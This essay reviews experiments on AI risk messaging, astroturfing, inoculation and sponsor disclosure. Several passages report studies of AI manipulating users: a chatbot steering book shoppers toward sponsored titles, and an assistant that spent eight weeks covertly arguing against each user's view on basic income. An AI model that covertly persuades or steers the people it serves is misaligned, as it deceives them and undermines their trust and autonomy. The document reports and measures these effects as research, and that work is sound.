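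Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the distraction theory predicts. It narrowly missed the cut-off, and the larger survey in June didn't reproduce it. These results are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers, though a small one could still exist. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

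The experiment doesn't test much of what the critics meant. Participants can rate every risk as very worrying, but an editor with room for one story about AI, or a committee with one free afternoon, has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, defends the critics on these grounds, arguing that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The original complaint was also about public discussion. A Nature editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

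A little evidence on that question comes from Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined opinion articles about AI and found that politicians and non-profit staff never wrote about long-term risk during the period studied. Most articles on long-term risk came from academics in mathematics, economics or philosophy, and none came from computer scientists. Extinction had evidently not displaced other topics in Swedish politicians' articles about AI, although the academics' articles may have taken space that editors would have given to something else. A better test would give editors or legislators' staff a fixed number of slots to fill after reading different headlines.

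### Does danger make a product more attractive?

The central assumption of the hype accusation is that people who hear that an AI system is dangerous will think it more capable, want it more, or value its maker more highly. Defenders reply that danger puts buyers off. Nobody appears to have tested either claim directly.

Several experiments come close. Hoes and Gilardi found higher capability ratings, which fits the first step of the theory, but a machine that could cause a catastrophe might still be bad at routine work such as preparing invoices. In their May survey, they also asked how powerful people thought AI was. The article's main results don't include the answers, but the two researchers have published their data, so someone could probably check.

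In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no effect. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they also gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks, and this changed their opinions substantially. Participants answered questions about topics such as loss of human control and the replacement of workers, but did not judge a particular company or say what they would pay for its product.

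A warning can accidentally advertise a system's abilities. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), researchers warned people about the risks of using chatbots for health advice. One participant took an example about privacy to mean that the AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. Critics describe this effect, but this example is one person's answer, and overall the warnings reduced trust in the chatbots.

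The best evidence on how warnings affect buyers of AI concerns job losses. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,000 British and American managers one of three two-minute videos. One presented evidence that AI displaces workers, another presented evidence that it raises productivity, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The displacement video reduced managers' intention to adopt or recommend AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two in three of the managers who watched it scored below the neutral group's average. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI.

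This result is some evidence against the hype theory. The video was frightening, but it also made AI look capable, since AI can displace workers only if it can do their work. It still put managers off, and they saw more risks and fewer benefits in AI. But warnings about extinction may affect people differently from warnings about job losses, and managers who state an intention may not act on it by, for example, cancelling a contract. Middle managers also have their own jobs to think about, whereas a chief executive who wants a smaller payroll, or an investor who hopes to profit from one, might find the same video attractive.

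Warnings about extinction may not be the best way to frighten voters into supporting new laws. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as unemployment and damage to mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to take AI risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to understate the effect of extinction warnings.

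Opinion polls can't show whether executives' warnings turned the public against AI, because respondents weren't randomly assigned to hear them. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and reports Altman's view that "doomerism" hasn't helped. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei denies that the warnings caused the hostility and blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised. The polls are consistent with both explanations.

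A proper experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show corporate buyers and professional investors the same test results for an invented model, and also show half of them a warning of catastrophe from its maker. They would then ask everyone how capable the model is and how much a subscription and the company are worth. Both groups need to see the same test results because a higher valuation might otherwise come from evidence of ability that accompanied the warning, as could have happened with Mythos.

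### Fake grassroots groups and forged comments

Experiments on astroturfing give clearer results. In one experiment on climate change, people who used the websites of fake grassroots organisations became less certain about the causes of global warming, and about humanity's part in it, than people who used the websites of genuine ones. That uncertainty may be enough for a sponsor who wants to prevent a law, because it gives people a reason to wait.

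Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed 2,353 people forged reader comments that took Russia's side, and the comments shifted their political opinions. In an abstract published by the University of Passau, Zerback and Töpfl also report that a few comments were enough to bias readers' impression of public opinion. This matters for AI policy because legislators may respond to what voters seem to want, even if no voters have changed their minds.

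The researchers also tried to protect people by *inoculation*, which means warning them about a manipulative message before they see it, sometimes with a rebuttal. Of the three versions tested, the only one that worked rebutted the same argument that the forged comments later made, and its effect soon wore off. A general warning about astroturfing would therefore probably do little for someone who later watches a paid video about Chinese AI. That viewer would need to hear a rebuttal of the video's specific argument shortly before watching, from someone who knew the video was coming.

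Inoculation may be even less effective outside the laboratory. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports experiments with 3,881 people, some of whom scrolled through an imitation of a real feed. Training participants to recognise emotionally manipulative language did not reduce their engagement with real tweets that used it. The experiments did not test astroturfing, but people scrolling past a paid influencer are about as distracted as participants scrolling through the imitation feed.

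### Does revealing the sponsor help?

Disclosing who paid for a message seems to harm the sponsor's reputation more reliably than it changes what people have already decided. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two studies in which 2,012 people shopped for a book, some with a chatbot that steered them towards sponsored titles. The researchers suspect that shoppers noticed the "Sponsored" label but didn't allow for it when they judged the chatbot's advice. Even after a full explanation of the manipulation, only a small share, about 5 percentage points, thought less of their choice. The vast majority kept the book, though some may have done so because they liked it. The studies also can't show whether a political opinion is easier or harder to give up than a book.

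Lock and Seele had participants read descriptions of lobbying and found that they considered an organisation barely trustworthy or authentic once they knew it was astroturfing, especially if they thought it astroturfed often.

Exposing an astroturfer also damages trust in genuine advocacy groups. *Poisoning the Well* reports two experiments in which participants' trust in advocacy groups in general fell significantly after they learned that a local advocacy organisation was a front for a corporation or a think tank. The harm therefore extends to genuine campaigners on the other side. A false accusation would presumably do the same damage if people believed it, which is a reason to want good evidence before making one. Safety groups and their opponents may each have made their own supporters look less genuine by accusing each other of astroturfing.

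Disclosing sponsors is still useful, because viewers who learn about the payment can at least discount the next video. But a label in small print, or an exposé six months later, probably won't return people to the opinions they would otherwise have had.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

For the most realistic experiment on covert persuasion, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups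 had an unmodified assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. If the question had been a ballot measure paying $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could be chance, since its margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. An index of three questions gives slightly better evidence that the covert persuasion had an effect.

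The chatbot usually had no chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent still never encountered it.

The rarity of persuasive conversations in the covert group explains only part of the difference. Being in that group raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot had no effect on anyone else, its effect on the people it reached was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

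Timing probably favoured the open conversation too, because participants gave their opinions straight after it. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues had the assistant praise social media to people they had paid to discuss it. The effect on opinion was 0.17 standard deviations at first but only 0.10 three weeks later. The 21 points might also shrink over time.

Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so ordinary customers might be less alert. Coefficient Giving, which funds much AI-safety work, paid for the experiment, and the main result is reassuring about one of the dangers such funders worry about.

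### What this implies for covert campaigns run by people

The covert chatbot, which moved opinion by 1 point compared with 21 for the open conversation, hid the fact that it was arguing at all. Velez and colleagues did not test whether people respond differently when they know who is paying, so the gap does not show that secretly sponsored campaigns persuade less than honest ones. An influencer reading Build American AI's script would hide only the sponsor. She would argue openly that America must beat China, and in that respect her case is closer to the open conversation.

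She also has advantages the chatbot lacked. She can raise the subject whenever she likes, and her followers chose to watch her. If fifty others say the same thing that week, viewers may conclude that everybody is worried about China. Zerback and Töpfl produced that impression with a few comments, but a private conversation with one assistant can't produce it.

But the 21-point figure doesn't apply to her either. Those participants were in a paid survey and talked to a chatbot that could answer their objections, whereas her viewers can swipe to the next video after three seconds. Velez and colleagues note that ordinary campaign advertisements have very small effects, about the size of their covert chatbot's. The effect of a hired video probably falls somewhere between the two figures. Finding out where would require an experiment that showed people the same video with the sponsor named and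 hidden.

The chatbot's difficulty in reaching people does apply to human campaigns. A paid message that few people watch will change few minds, however well its sponsor hides. But some campaigns can succeed without persuading the public. The broadband industry's fake comments in 2017, for example, were meant to help a regulator justify a decision.
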